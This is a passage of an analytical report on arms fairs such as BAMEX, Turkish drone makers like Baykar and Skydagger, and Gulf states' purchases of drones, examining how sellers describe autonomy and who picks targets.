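BAMEX, in Mali's capital, Bamako, is an example of an arms fair hosted by a buyer. Mali's defence ministry and a Turkish company, The Peak Defense, held the second edition from 9 to 13 November 2026. Le Challenger's *BAMEX comme Bamako expo* (2026) describes a fair closed to the general public, with three days of stands for official delegations and accredited buyers, then two days of demonstrations on the firing range at Koulikoro. Turkey's defence ministry and its procurement agency sent delegations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Afrika'daki savunma sanayisi buluşması BAMEX kapılarını açtı*.

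Harun Saraç, who runs the fair, said in Anadolu Agency's *Afrika'daki savunma sanayisi fuarı BAMEX "5 benzemezi" buluşturdu* that exhibitors needed export permits to bring their products to Bamako for demonstrations, but not to send them to other fairs. If so, a supplier's government gets its first chance to block the export before the buyer has seen the weapon fly. But an official considering a permit for a few samples is unlikely to examine how an army would use a few thousand.

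The Turkish firm Skydagger exhibited the TOYCA 05, a fixed-wing attack drone. Yıldırım (2026), in *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı*, reported from the fair on 10 November that the model had reached series production and that Skydagger had delivered 75,000 one-way attack drones to more than 30 countries since its founding in 2024. That total covers all the company's models, and the article does not identify a buyer, price or delivery date.

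The demonstration days followed on 12 and 13 November. When the fair closed, Saraç hoped for sales like those after the first edition but announced none. At that point, the only public record of the TOYCA 05 in Mali was a stand at the fair. Yet a reader who saw the headline about exports to 30 countries, datelined Bamako, could easily have concluded that Mali had bought the drone. Mali may have ordered it privately afterwards, since neither Mali nor its suppliers have much reason to publish an order.

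Saraç's more interesting claim, if true, is that 80% of the exhibitors at the first edition had shipped products afterwards and were still active in the market. That would be about eleven of the 14 Turkish companies that took part in 2025. But he organises the fair and sells the stands, and he gave no list of products or sums.

### How sellers describe autonomy

Researchers have studied arms fairs, but seldom what sellers there claim about autonomy. *Booth Babes, Drones and Desire* (2025) uses fieldwork at fairs in 2023 and 2024 to examine the sexual politics of the industry's corporate culture. The Omega Research Foundation has monitored fairs for more than thirty years, tracking new products, supplier networks and the promotion of abusive equipment, according to *New arms fair and exhibitor data added to Omega's website*. It now publishes data on fairs with the Campaign Against Arms Trade.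 Most evidence on how companies market autonomy comes from their catalogues and videos.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Its sources included makers' brochures and factsheets, as Bode and Watts explain in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). They found that makers advertise most of these weapons as "human-in-the-loop", meaning the operator must authorise a strike on a target the system has marked, watches through a data link, and can call off the attack. They could not establish from open sources how good that control is, and asked states to release more detail, including how armies train the operators.

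They also found mentions of AI for only two of the munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Three years later Baykar, Turkey's best-known drone maker, presented three new expendable weapons at SAHA. Vatan's *Baykar SAHA EXPO 2026'da geleceğin teknolojilerini sergileyecek* (2026), a preview that closely resembles advertising copy, describes one as having AI-supported "autonomous strike" abilities and another as having AI-supported "full autonomy". Neither phrase makes clear whether the software or the crew chooses the target.

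One company's launch does not establish a trend, and the Kargu-2's maker stopped talking about autonomous modes and adopted the phrase "Man-in-the-Loop principle", which the ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) quotes. Makers seem to choose their words to suit the audience, telling a general worried about jamming that the drone works without a link and a journalist asking about killer robots that it has an operator.

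Sellers at arms fairs mostly offer claims of combat use as evidence of testing. *Inside the global arms industry*, published in The Conversation, describes "combat-tested" drones displayed near "battle-proven" missiles at DSEI, London's large arms fair. Those labels suggest that somebody has used the weapon, but they leave out how often it missed, what else it hit and who picked the targets. Yıldırım's report on Skydagger's stand covers the drones' range, speed, endurance and warhead weight, but not how they select a target. Catalogues can also use euphemisms for killing. One from the American firm AeroVironment, quoted in The Spectator Australia, credited a loitering munition with "anti-armour & anti-personnel effects".

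Legal review barely features in this publicity. GAMI summarised 70 panel sessions with 151 speakers as covering the latest capabilities and how to integrate them. A panel may well have covered the law without GAMI mentioning it, but sellers have little reason to raise the subject because the duty to review falls on the state. Yet the buyer's lawyers cannot review a system without technical data that only the seller has.

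### Do fairs create demand or publicise it?

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze's *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (2025) makes the best case that demonstrations shape what armies think they need. It analyses promotional videos from two American firms, Palantir and Anduril, for software that helps commanders make decisions. The videos left out civilian deaths, malfunctions and bad decisions. They also let the companies pose as experts on future war and describe a future in which armies without such software lose. In a shorter piece, *Demonstrating the Future of War* (Opinio Juris, 2025), the vision of future war also includes masses of expendable autonomous weapons directed by command software.

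The article is careful work, but the films it studies address Western governments and circulate online. It does not test whether any ministry changed its plans after watching one, and it acknowledges that not every viewer accepts the message. Applying its argument to an officer in Riyadh or Hanoi is an inference, but a reasonable one, since exhibitors at a fair have the same motive and a captive audience.

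The opposite view is that fairs display decisions governments have already made. Evidence from IDEX supports this view, as Tawazun announced 13 contracts on the first day, too many to have been negotiated that day. In Istanbul, Görgün predicted $8 billion on a Tuesday and nearly all of it had been announced by Friday, which also suggests that most of the paperwork already existed.

Mali's demand for new military technology came from its war and existed before the BAMEX arms fair. At the press conference before the fair, according to Le Challenger, the minister delegate for defence, General Oumarou Diarra, presented innovation as a strategic necessity and no longer a choice. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze found almost exactly the same message in the videos, but Diarra's own reason was that the armed groups his soldiers fight now use drones. The fair could still influence which technology he bought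 and from whom.

Fairs therefore probably do least for a buyer like the UAE, which has its own procurement agency and arms industry and uses fairs mainly to announce results. They may do more for a ministry with few specialists, which learns from sellers what is available. Such a ministry is also the least likely to ask for test data that sellers have not offered.

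## How did Turkey become a supplier of drones with autonomous functions?

Turkey imported most of its weapons for much of the twentieth century, and its suppliers cut it off more than once. Today its companies sell drones at fairs in Turkey and abroad, and several advertise software that can find and strike a target. Tracing the industry's growth is easier than establishing how much of that software works as advertised.

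### Embargoes, state money and war

*Turkey* (Bastian, 2024) attributes the country's move to domestic arms production to foreign embargoes, export restrictions and sanctions. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo from 1975 to 1978 after Turkey's military intervention in Cyprus, and Germany restricted its arms exports to Turkey in 1992. In late 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the SSB, Turkey's defence procurement agency, because Turkey had bought the Russian S-400 air defence system. Washington had also expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme. US arms sales to Turkey have since fallen by more than 80%, Ufuk Necat Tasci, a professor of international relations, told The New Arab.

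The embargoes explain why Turkey wanted its own arms industry, but they explain less about why that industry did well in drones. Turkey still has gaps in air defence and in jet and tank engines, and *Can Turkey's defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara?* (Güvenç, 2026) concludes that the industry cannot yet give the government the independence it seeks in foreign policy. A country with a modest budget and few specialists cannot match American or European companies across the whole range of weapons. Armed drones offered an opening because a slow propeller aircraft with a camera and light missiles needs no advanced jet engine, and because the United States, which led the field, sold such aircraft to very few countries. Turkey asked for American armed drones and did not get them.

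Two decades of state investment built up the industry, according to a Reuters analysis in The Jerusalem Post (2026). In the five years to 2025, the SSB doubled the number of research projects it funds, to more than 1,400. Baykar (2026), however, says in a summary of its 2025 results that it has paid for all its projects itself since it began work on drones in 2003, and that exports have brought in 83% of its revenue over that time.

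Both accounts can be true. A company can pay for its own development and still depend on the state for early orders and export permits. An average over more than twenty years does not show the period when Turkish forces were Baykar's main customer. Baykar has also had political support, since its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law.

Turkey used Baykar's TB2 against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in south-eastern Turkey and northern Iraq, and also flew it in Syria and Libya. STM's Kargu-2 appeared in Libya too, though how it attacked there is disputed. Azerbaijan used the TB2 against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and Bastian calls it a "game changer" in that war. Ukraine has used it against Russia. Most of Baykar's customers signed after the 2020 campaigns, but Qatar and Ukraine had ordered TB2s earlier, so combat alone did not create the export market.

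Much of the public evidence for the TB2's success is video from its own cameras, and the armies that released it naturally chose footage of hits. Because operators picked the targets in those campaigns, the TB2's combat record doesn't show how well the software in Baykar's newer products recognises a tank or a radar, though it is a reasonable guide to the TB2's endurance and accuracy.

### Who makes which drones

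Baykar, a private family company, makes large reusable drones: the TB2, the TB3 for ships, the heavier Akinci and the jet-powered Kizilelma. It competes with other Turkish companies. *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* (Hürriyet Daily News), which summarises a Forbes analysis, reports that Arab countries have also acquired the Anka-S and Aksungur from Turkish Aerospace Industries, and that Saudi Arabia agreed in 2021 to build Vestel's Karayel-SU under licence. STM, a state-controlled company, makes the much smaller Kargu. Aselsan supplies electronics, including camera and sensor turrets, and Roketsan makes missiles, so buyers of a Baykar drone usually get products from several Turkish companies.

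Skydagger belongs to a newer group of companies that make small attack drones in bulk. Its RTF 10" is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video. According to Yıldırım, it has a range of 10 kilometres, a flight time of 16 minutes and a 3-kilogram warhead. Skydagger also sells HUNTER, an interceptor used against other drones. The company claims to have delivered 75,000 attack drones to more than 30 countries, an average of about 2,500 each. Yıldırım reported the number as fact, while the Indonesian newspaper Republika, in *Baru 2 Tahun, Perusahaan Drone Turki Ini Ekspor 75 Ribu Unit* (2026), attributed it to the company. Although the figure comes from the seller, it is not implausible given how many small drones armies use up in Ukraine.

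Skydagger also says it is working to set up factories in five unnamed countries. It says this would give those countries production skills and let it build closer to local demand. The buyers would still depend on Turkey unless the factories made their own parts instead of assembling Turkish ones.

The boundaries between these companies are becoming less clear. In 2026 Baykar added expendable attack drones to its range. In November it flew a TB2 that carried 16 Skydagger FPV drones and released two of them over a test area. *Bayraktar TB2 FPV kamikaze dronlarla hedefini vurdu* (Atar, 2026) reports that operators on the ground then steered the two drones to their targets over a radio link relayed by the TB2. This test was a step away from autonomy, because the relay let people keep control of small drones far from their own position.

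### Flying without a pilot and choosing a target

The table shows which parts of flight were handled by software and, separately, how each system got its target. It covers tests that the makers or the trade press have described.

| System | What it is | What software did in flight | How it got its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 and TB3 | Armed drones | Took off, followed a route, landed | Operator |
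| Akinci | Larger armed drone | Same as the TB2 | Operator |
| Kargu | Small loitering munition | Flew in a swarm | Operator, according to STM, which once advertised an autonomous mode |
| K2 | Large one-way attack drone | Held formation with nine others; navigated without satellite signals | Coordinates entered in advance |
| Sivrisinek | Smaller one-way attack drone | Flew in a swarm of ten | Coordinates entered in advance |
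| Kizilelma | Uncrewed jet fighter | Flew without a pilot, at times under the control of a crewed jet | Targets set before the test |

The TB2 and Akinci automate the routine parts of a flight, while an operator watches the camera feed, marks a target and releases the weapon. Manufacturers' announcements can make it unclear which functions are autonomous. Bayraktar Tech (2026) reports that in Steadfast Dart 2026, a NATO exercise in the Baltic Sea, the TB3 showed its "short-runway autonomous takeoff capability" from the Turkish ship Anadolu and then hit "designated surface targets" with two small missiles. The drone took off autonomously, but somebody had chosen its targets.

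Researchers debating autonomous weapons discuss STM's Kargu more than any other Turkish weapon, but there is little evidence about it. Defence Security Asia's *Türkiye Executes First Live-Fire Swarm Drone Attack* reports a test with live warheads, more than 1,000 units built for Turkish forces, and export orders from unnamed countries. It also describes anti-jamming antennas and work on navigation without satellite signals. A successful swarm strike shows that several munitions can coordinate an attack, but not whether the crew or the software assigned the targets.

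Baykar unveiled the K2 kamikaze drone in March 2026. Baykar's *K2 KAMIKAZE UAV TAKES THE FIELD* (2026) gives it a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, a 200-kilogram warhead and an endurance of over 13 hours. On 13 and 14 March, five K2s flew in formation over the Gulf of Saros, each using sensors and software to work out its position relative to the others and keep its place. The K2 can also estimate its position by scanning the terrain with its cameras, which matters because armies now routinely jam satellite navigation. Baykar listed two methods of attack, a "visual lock-on" through the camera and a strike on coordinates. Both can be used against a target that a person has picked.

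In April, Baykar went further and announced that the K2 and the smaller Sivrisinek had demonstrated "AI-supported automatic target detection and automatic strike capabilities" (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). In Baykar's (2026) account of the demonstration at the test centre on 17 April, five K2s took off within five minutes and flew patrol patterns, and ten Sivrisineks joined below them. A group of Sivrisineks then dived on "the designated coordinates", after which one K2 left the swarm, dived on designated coordinates and made a pass. Baykar does not describe any point at which software searched an area, recognised an object and decided to attack it. The company may have tested that ability out of view, but the dives show only that the drones could fly precisely to a point that someone had entered.

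On 1 August, ten Baykar K2 drones took off together, held formation and landed in sequence. Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* (2026) concludes that the drones can keep their positions and navigate relative to one another in a formation twice the earlier size. It treats target detection and strike as claims about the whole system, not as results of this flight. It also cites independent coverage of the April test, which describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which operators supervise the mission while software manages formation and spacing. This arrangement concerns how the drones fly, so it does not show who would choose their targets.

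Baykar's claim, if true, would affect the K2's legal status. A K2 that can only fly to coordinates works much like a cruise missile, because a person has chosen what it will hit. If it can also detect and attack targets by itself, it meets the Geneva definition, even if its crews only ever enter coordinates.

The K2 may not stay a one-way weapon. Anadolu Agency's *K2 Kamikaze İHA, kamikaze kullanımına yeni bir boyut kattı* reported on 5 December 2026 that Selçuk Bayraktar had released footage of the drone's first live firing. The K2 dropped an AZAK E6 munition, which Bayraktar said hit its target, and flew back to base. It worked as an armed drone in that test, although Baykar still calls it a kamikaze.

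The autonomy that Baykar has shown still affects human control. One crew can hardly examine every target for ten drones as carefully as it would for one. Drones built to fly through heavy jamming may also lose the radio link an operator needs to approve or stop an attack. Without that link, a long-range drone has to strike a place chosen before launch or rely on its own software to find a target. Good navigation and formation flying make the ability to choose targets more useful to an army, though they do not provide that ability.

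The Sivrisinek drone had circulated abroad long before its maker, Baykar, presented it in April 2026 as its own original design. Sauer (2026), in *SAHA 2026* for the defence publisher Janes, instead identifies it as a joint Turkish-Pakistani project earlier known as the YIHA III. Sauer describes a cheap, "fire-and-forget" drone with a camera for targeting and guidance. The term means that the crew need not guide the drone after launch, so it could apply to a drone that flies to fixed coordinates as well as to one that searches for a target. *Baykar displays previously little-known one-way attack UAV* (Binnie, 2026) notes that Albania had shown the drone at an air force anniversary in April 2025. TurDef's *Baykar Demonstrates Sivrisinek and K2 Kamikaze UAVs* (2026) reports that observers had also spotted it in Pakistan and Ukraine years before the unveiling. The drones seen abroad may not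 have had the swarm software, which an update could add.

Another Baykar weapon, the Mizrak loitering munition, may come closer to choosing its own target. One version has a radio-frequency seeker that can detect radars autonomously, according to Defence Blog's *Turkish firm Baykar develops kamikaze drone with 1,000km strike range* (2026). This resembles the Harpy, an older radar-hunting munition. Software can recognise a radar's signal far more easily than a vehicle in a camera image. If the Mizrak can attack any matching radar it finds, it is an autonomous weapon. But a crew could also use the seeker only to home in on a radar they have already located.

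Kizilelma attracts the most attention, but its published tests concern weapons and flight. On 29 November 2025 it hit an aerial target beyond visual range for the first time, in a test that *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) describes as using only Turkish equipment. *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* (Jennings, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a pilot in a crewed M-346 jet took control of a Kizilelma in flight, which kept a person in charge from a nearby cockpit. In July, according to Baykar's news page, the drone struck with a supersonic missile and then hit designated targets with munitions from its internal bay. Indonesia is due to receive the aircraft from 2028.

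### What the export totals contain

Turkey's headline figures cover all defence and aviation exports. Almost all of them come from Haluk Görgün, the head of the SSB.

| Period | Defence and aviation exports |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.4 billion |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion |
| 2025 | $10.05 billion |
| January–July 2026 | $5.79 billion |
| 12 months to July 2026 | $11.2 billion |
| January–November 2026 | $9.3 billion |
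| 12 months to November 2026 | $11.85 billion |

Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's defense, aviation exports cross $10B threshold in 2025* gives the annual figures, Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026) gives the July figures, and Anadolu Agency's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı* gives the latest ones. The last two rows imply that exports in December 2025 were about $2.55 billion, a quarter of that year's total. Deliveries are evidently concentrated at the end of the year, so a twelve-month total is a safer measure than an eleven-month one.

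New contracts are a separate number. They came to $17.8 billion in 2025, far more than the $10.05 billion that Turkey exported that year.

Drones made up about a fifth of defence exports in 2025, the latest year with a breakdown. The trade minister, Ömer Bolat, put exports of uncrewed aircraft at $2.1 billion and those of rockets, missiles and smart munitions at $3.7 billion, according to Al-Monitor. Baykar alone reports $2.2 billion of exports that year, more than the minister's figure for all Turkish drone makers. The company may count training, ground stations or weapons that officials record elsewhere. It is also unclear whether officials count an expendable attack drone as an aircraft or a munition. Görgün gave no breakdown for the first seven months of 2026, and none of these figures separates drones with autonomous targeting from the rest.

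Reuters reports that Turkey supplies about 65% of the armed drones in use worldwide. This figure must refer to large reusable aircraft, because Russia and Ukraine use small armed drones in far greater numbers. With that share, Turkish design choices may have a large influence on how other countries' forces learn to use armed drones.

### Why African governments buy Turkish drones

Analysts told Reuters that buyers choose Turkish weapons because they are cheaper, arrive sooner and are easier to adapt. Sellers and commentators often add that Turkey attaches few political conditions. Many African governments are fighting armed groups, and few have an arms industry of their own. Mali, whose military government broke with France in 2022, has since received both TB2s and Akincis.

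The main argument in allAfrica's *Türkiye's Security Export* (2026) is price. According to its headline, Africa's new air force costs less than a fighter jet's spare parts. The comparison is loose, but it fits the TB2, which press reports have usually priced at around $5 million. The Akinci appears to cost much more. Countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have spent $6.81 billion on 218 of them, according to Shephard's *Akinci*, an average of about $31 million each. That average may include weapons, training and investment in factories, so it may overstate what an African air force pays for the aircraft alone. Price also does not easily explain a preference for Turkey over China, which sells cheap armed drones too and sold them in Africa first.

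Fast delivery is probably a stronger reason to buy Turkish drones. Shephard contrasts billion-dollar industrial partnerships in the Middle East with rapid deliveries of ready-made Akincis in Africa. A government losing ground to insurgents gains little from a better aircraft that arrives in five years. Reuters notes that many Western manufacturers are short of capacity or face long procurement cycles.

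The political argument is plausible but hard to test. TRT World's *Why Türkiye’s moral framing of its defence sector matters* argues that countries in North and West Africa see Turkish systems as "political reassurance" as well as affordable equipment. It links this to Turkey's own experience of embargoes, which have also covered drone components. TRT World belongs to the Turkish state broadcaster, so the article is better evidence of how Turkey markets these systems than of why Mali buys them. Because the contracts are secret, the belief that Turkey imposes few conditions rests largely on who receives its drones, including military governments that Western suppliers avoid. Whatever the contracts say, Turkey can also put pressure on customers that need its spare parts and munitions.

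According to Hürriyet Daily News, Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought Chinese armed drones after the United States declined to supply its own, then turned to Turkish ones as their relations with Ankara improved. Neither price nor delivery time explains the change, which suggests that buyers also use drone purchases to build a relationship with the seller's government.

Flexible industrial terms matter much less in Africa, where most purchases are of finished aircraft, than in Saudi Arabia, whose Akinci contract includes technology transfer. That may change if Skydagger builds its planned factories in Africa. On a smaller scale, the South African company Paramount has fitted an Aselsan targeting turret to its Mwari light attack aircraft. According to Quwa, both companies describe this as a way to enter markets, not as a response to a customer's request.

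SIPRI's data on arms transfers allow a partial check, because they count deliveries of major weapons and value them by production cost, so press announcements do not inflate the totals. In 2020–24 Turkey supplied 1.7% of world arms exports, about double its share in the previous five years. Its three largest customers were the UAE, Pakistan and Qatar. Reuters found that $5.6 billion of Turkey's $10 billion in defence exports in 2025 went to Europe and the United States. African sales therefore seem to matter more for the number of governments involved and how soon they use the drones in war than for the money. The SIPRI data can confirm that the drones arrived, but they do not cover which rival offers a ministry turned down, or why.

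African air forces have received TB2s and Akincis, armed drones whose operators choose the targets. But Baykar has signed export contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akinci, and Quwa points out that these customers are potential buyers of the K2 and Sivrisinek. In the April demonstration, the TB2, TB3 and Akinci flew alongside the attack drones and filmed them. An air force that already has trained crews and works with Baykar could add expendable drones to its fleet without searching for a new supplier. As of August 2026, neither Baykar nor the SSB had announced a production contract, a Turkish order or an export customer for the K2.

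## How do the Gulf states buy and build autonomous systems?

The UAE and Qatar are among Turkey's largest arms customers, and Saudi Arabia has ordered Akinci drones, but none of the three relies on Turkey alone. *Emerging Defence Technologies in the Middle East* (Bazoobandi, 2025) reproduces data from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that record seven transfers of armed drones to the UAE and five to Saudi Arabia between 1995 and 2023. Turkey and China were the main suppliers to both. Each transfer can be a sale, a lease or a gift, so the data show the range of suppliers better than the size of the fleets.

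Both governments also want their purchases to create local industry. This matters for autonomous weapons because a buyer of finished drones depends on the seller for updates, which can change whether a person or the software picks the target. A local factory removes that dependence only if the buyer also gets the code.

### EDGE and the Emirati arms industry

The UAE government created EDGE, a state-owned defence group, in November 2019. Rashid (2026), in *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry*, writes that the government merged more than 20 Emirati companies to secure the country's military independence and build an export business. By late 2025 the group had more than 35 entities, according to a company press release carried by Zawya.

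EDGE reports that it makes more than 80% of its 220 or so products in the UAE. Because this is a share of products, a drone assembled in Abu Dhabi with a foreign engine and foreign chips could count as made in the UAE. Bazoobandi also cites orders worth just over 100 million dirhams ($27 million) that Halcon, EDGE's smart-weapons subsidiary, placed with 26 Emirati manufacturers. Those orders are small compared with the 25 billion dirhams of contracts that the UAE announced at IDEX 2025.

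The table covers four of the group's uncrewed systems and what their published descriptions reveal about targeting.

| System | What it is | Published features | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| QX series | Loitering munitions | "AI targeting"; endurance of 1.5 to 16 hours | Unclear |
| THeMIS | Ground vehicle from Milrem, an Estonian subsidiary | Planned version with a remotely operated weapon station and 70mm rockets, mainly against drones | Operator, from the description |
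| Garmoosha | Cargo drone | Carries 120 kg; range of 150 km | Not applicable |
| Omen | Drone under development with Anduril | Aircraft share sensor data and coordinate their routes | No strike role announced |

"AI targeting" is as ambiguous as Baykar's phrases. Who picks the target matters more when a munition can stay in the air for 16 hours.

EDGE's main customer is its own government. Naval Today's *EDGE supports UAE Navy trial of autonomous systems* (2026) reports that in October the group led the integration of its autonomous systems for a UAE Navy demonstration of Emirati and allied uncrewed maritime technology. The UAE has exported few uncrewed weapons. The think tank recorded three transfers of armed drones and one of loitering munitions from the UAE up to 2023, against 47 transfers of armed drones from Turkey. EDGE's best-publicised export orders have been for crewed ships for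 Angola and Kuwait. Rashid notes growing scrutiny of how and where buyers use EDGE's systems, and reports of Emirati-supplied weapons in Sudan have drawn the most.

EDGE acquires foreign technology partly by buying the companies that own it. In 2023 it bought Milrem, whose vehicles Ukrainian forces have used to carry cargo and evacuate casualties. It then tried to buy 30% of Fire Point, Ukraine's leading maker of long-range drones and missiles, for $760 million, valuing the firm at about $2.5 billion. EDGE applied to Ukraine's competition authority on 30 December 2025, two months before the war with Iran. According to DroneXL (2026), the authority returned the application without a formal review because it did not meet certain required criteria, which the authority did not specify. The authority later said it had received no new application, according to dev.ua's *Acquisition of a stake in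 Fire Point by investors from the UAE*.

EDGE also forms joint ventures, and headlines about them often overstate what has been agreed. In June 2026, EDGE and the French company Safran signed a term sheet, an outline of an intended deal, to develop missiles together (Army Technology, *EDGE and Safran Sign Joint Venture Term Sheet for Next-Generation Missile Development*, 2026). The same week, EDGE joined Leonardo of Italy to work on airborne radars and market the M-346 jet. The $4.64 billion in the headline of Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's Edge teams up with Leonardo to target $4.64bn defence systems orders* (2026) is the value of the orders the two companies hope to win.

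EDGE's partnership with Anduril, an American maker of autonomous military systems, is further along. In November 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture, the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance, to build, sell and maintain drones in the UAE. Its first product is Omen, which takes off vertically and cruises like an aeroplane. Anduril has spent $850 million on the underlying technology, and EDGE is adding nearly $200 million. The UAE has ordered the first 50 aircraft, and the companies aim to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. The alliance will build for the UAE and other allies, while Anduril expects to fill American orders from its factory in Ohio.

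Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE ink joint venture for drone sales* (2025) reported that the venture had launched and already had orders. But the companies wrote in their own release that they were still finalising the arrangements, which needed American and Emirati approval, and that individual projects might need approval too. The UAE has a firm order for an aircraft still in development, and neither company appears to have announced a delivery since.

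EDGE will get access to Lattice, Anduril's command software, but will not own it. Because Anduril updates Lattice continuously, it will retain considerable influence over what Omen can do. Omen's planned missions are surveillance, resupply, communications relay and sensing for air defence. As announced, it is not an autonomous weapon, though its modular design would make it easier to arm.

### Saudi Arabia's target and the Akinci contract

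Saudi Arabia wants domestic industry to supply half of its military purchases by 2030. GAMI, the government body that regulates the sector, put the share at about a quarter in 2024, up from 4% in 2018. The target covers services as well as equipment, so the share can rise without Saudi industry learning to design drones. For example, the kingdom agreed to set up a helicopter maintenance company with Boeing, and that kind of work can count toward the target.

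Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI), which the state launched in 2017, is the main company charged with meeting the target. Bazoobandi reports that its revenue grew by nearly 3,000% from almost nothing, which took it to 98th among the world's arms companies by 2022. It has since raised nearly $2 billion from banks to build factories and buy companies. It is short of skilled technicians, its products cost more than foreign equivalents, and it faces competition from EDGE.

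American arms suspensions gave Saudi Arabia a reason to persist. The United States stopped selling it precision-guided munitions in 2016 because of the Saudi war in Yemen, and President Biden halted sales of offensive weapons in 2021. That halt ended in August 2024 with a $750 million shipment.

Baykar signed its Akinci contract with the Saudi defence ministry in 2023, between the halt and the shipment. The contract covers exports and cooperation, and Baykar is to provide training, technical support and logistics. SAMI signed three memoranda of understanding with Turkish companies, including Baykar and Aselsan, on transferring technology and producing drones in the kingdom. The memoranda are weaker evidence of local production than the contract is of the purchase.

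It is unclear how many aircraft Saudi Arabia will receive and how much of the work its own factories will do. Shephard's total of 218 Akincis covers every customer, so it does not show the Saudi share. Training is better documented. On 25 September 2026 Anadolu Agency reported that 15 Saudi naval pilots and 15 mechanical and electronics technicians had graduated from Baykar's centre at Çorlu. In its background on the Akinci contract, the report says the aircraft "will enter" Saudi service. That wording, three years after the signing, suggests that deliveries had not begun, though news agencies often reuse old background paragraphs. The technicians matter as much as the pilots, because a navy that can repair its own drones needs fewer Turkish staff on its bases.

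Because an Akinci's operator chooses the target, the contract does not by itself bring autonomous targeting to Saudi Arabia.

Qatar buys on a smaller scale and has no company of EDGE's size. It was already a TB2 customer when it signed a defence pact with Ukraine in March 2026. The pact covers high-tech projects and sharing expertise in countering missiles and drones, according to Ford and Martin (2026, *Zelenskyy visits Doha as Ukraine, Qatar sign defense pact*).

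### What each supplier offers

| Supplier | Capability | Technology transfer | Political conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Armed drones, at a time when Washington refused to sell its own | A 2017 plan for a Saudi drone factory | Few known |
| United States | Patriot missiles, interceptor drones, command software | Joint production with EDGE, subject to approval | Congressional review, limits on end use, risk of suspension |
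| Turkey | Armed drones with crew training | Saudi memoranda on local production | Few known; depends on relations with Ankara |
| Ukraine | Interceptor drones, electronic warfare, experienced instructors | Planned production in both countries | Wartime export limits; seeks Patriot missiles and energy in return |

No supplier offers everything in the table, which is the simplest explanation for why the Gulf states buy from all four. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* lists other reasons for them to diversify, including strain on American factories, rising prices, shifts in US foreign policy and American limits on how buyers use the equipment. Bazoobandi adds a diplomatic motive. Buying Turkish drones shows Washington that Riyadh has alternatives, but is less provocative than buying Chinese ones because Turkey belongs to NATO.

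The Chinese contracts are as secret as the Turkish ones, so either may contain conditions. Chinese supply carries a different risk for countries that want to build their own drones, because Beijing has restricted exports of the microelectronics they need.

Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, expects middle powers, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, to use their ties to several great powers to shape rules on military AI instead of deferring to Washington or Beijing. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate how a Gulf army uses its weapons, but it also leaves the buyer as the only party that sees the whole arsenal. If an Emirati officer connects an American sensor network to a Turkish drone carrying an Emirati munition, no foreign government will have examined the combination. The Emirati company EDGE has already agreed to fit one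 of its guided munitions to the Turkish TB2 drone, according to Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026).

### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with strikes on the UAE and neighbouring states. By 8 April the UAE's defence ministry had counted 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones that its forces had tried to stop, whether or not they succeeded.

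Drones outnumbered missiles by four to one, but the Gulf had prepared mainly for missiles. Its governments had spent about $50 billion on modern air defences, most of it to stop ballistic missiles, according to Шподарева (2026), *Мільярди на захист від дронів*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting. Bloomberg put the cost of a Shahed, Iran's standard one-way attack drone, at about $30,000 and that of a PAC-3, the most advanced Patriot interceptor, at more than $4 million. Firing one PAC-3 at each of the UAE's 2,256 drones would have cost about $9 billion, while the drones themselves were worth less than $70 million. The UAE did not defend itself that way, and at that cost it could not have done so for long.

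Supply was as serious a problem as price. The Moshe Dayan Center reports that in the first 72 hours the Gulf states fired more PAC-3 missiles than Lockheed Martin makes in a year. At one point they had used some 80% of their stock. Even very rich buyers cannot replace these missiles quickly, because they come from a single production line with a queue of several years.

Governments therefore looked for cheap interceptors, mostly small drones that hit other drones or explode next to them. By September they had announced or approved more than $5 billion of defence contracts, with American, German and Australian companies among the bidders. Bloomberg's total may include the US approval of a possible sale by Anduril to Kuwait, worth an estimated $1.98 billion, which would be about two-fifths of the sum. Quantities and prices often change in the negotiations that follow such approvals (Breaking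 Defense, *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait*, 2026).

The US State Department announced its approval of the sale of an Anduril counter-drone system to Kuwait on 5 June, days after Iranian missiles and drones hit Kuwait's airport and killed one person. *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (Binnie, 2026) lists two kinds of interceptor drone, Roadrunner-M and Anvil, along with launch boxes, surveillance towers, jamming equipment, an operations centre and the Lattice software. Kuwait would be buying a complete network, which is the easiest arrangement to automate.

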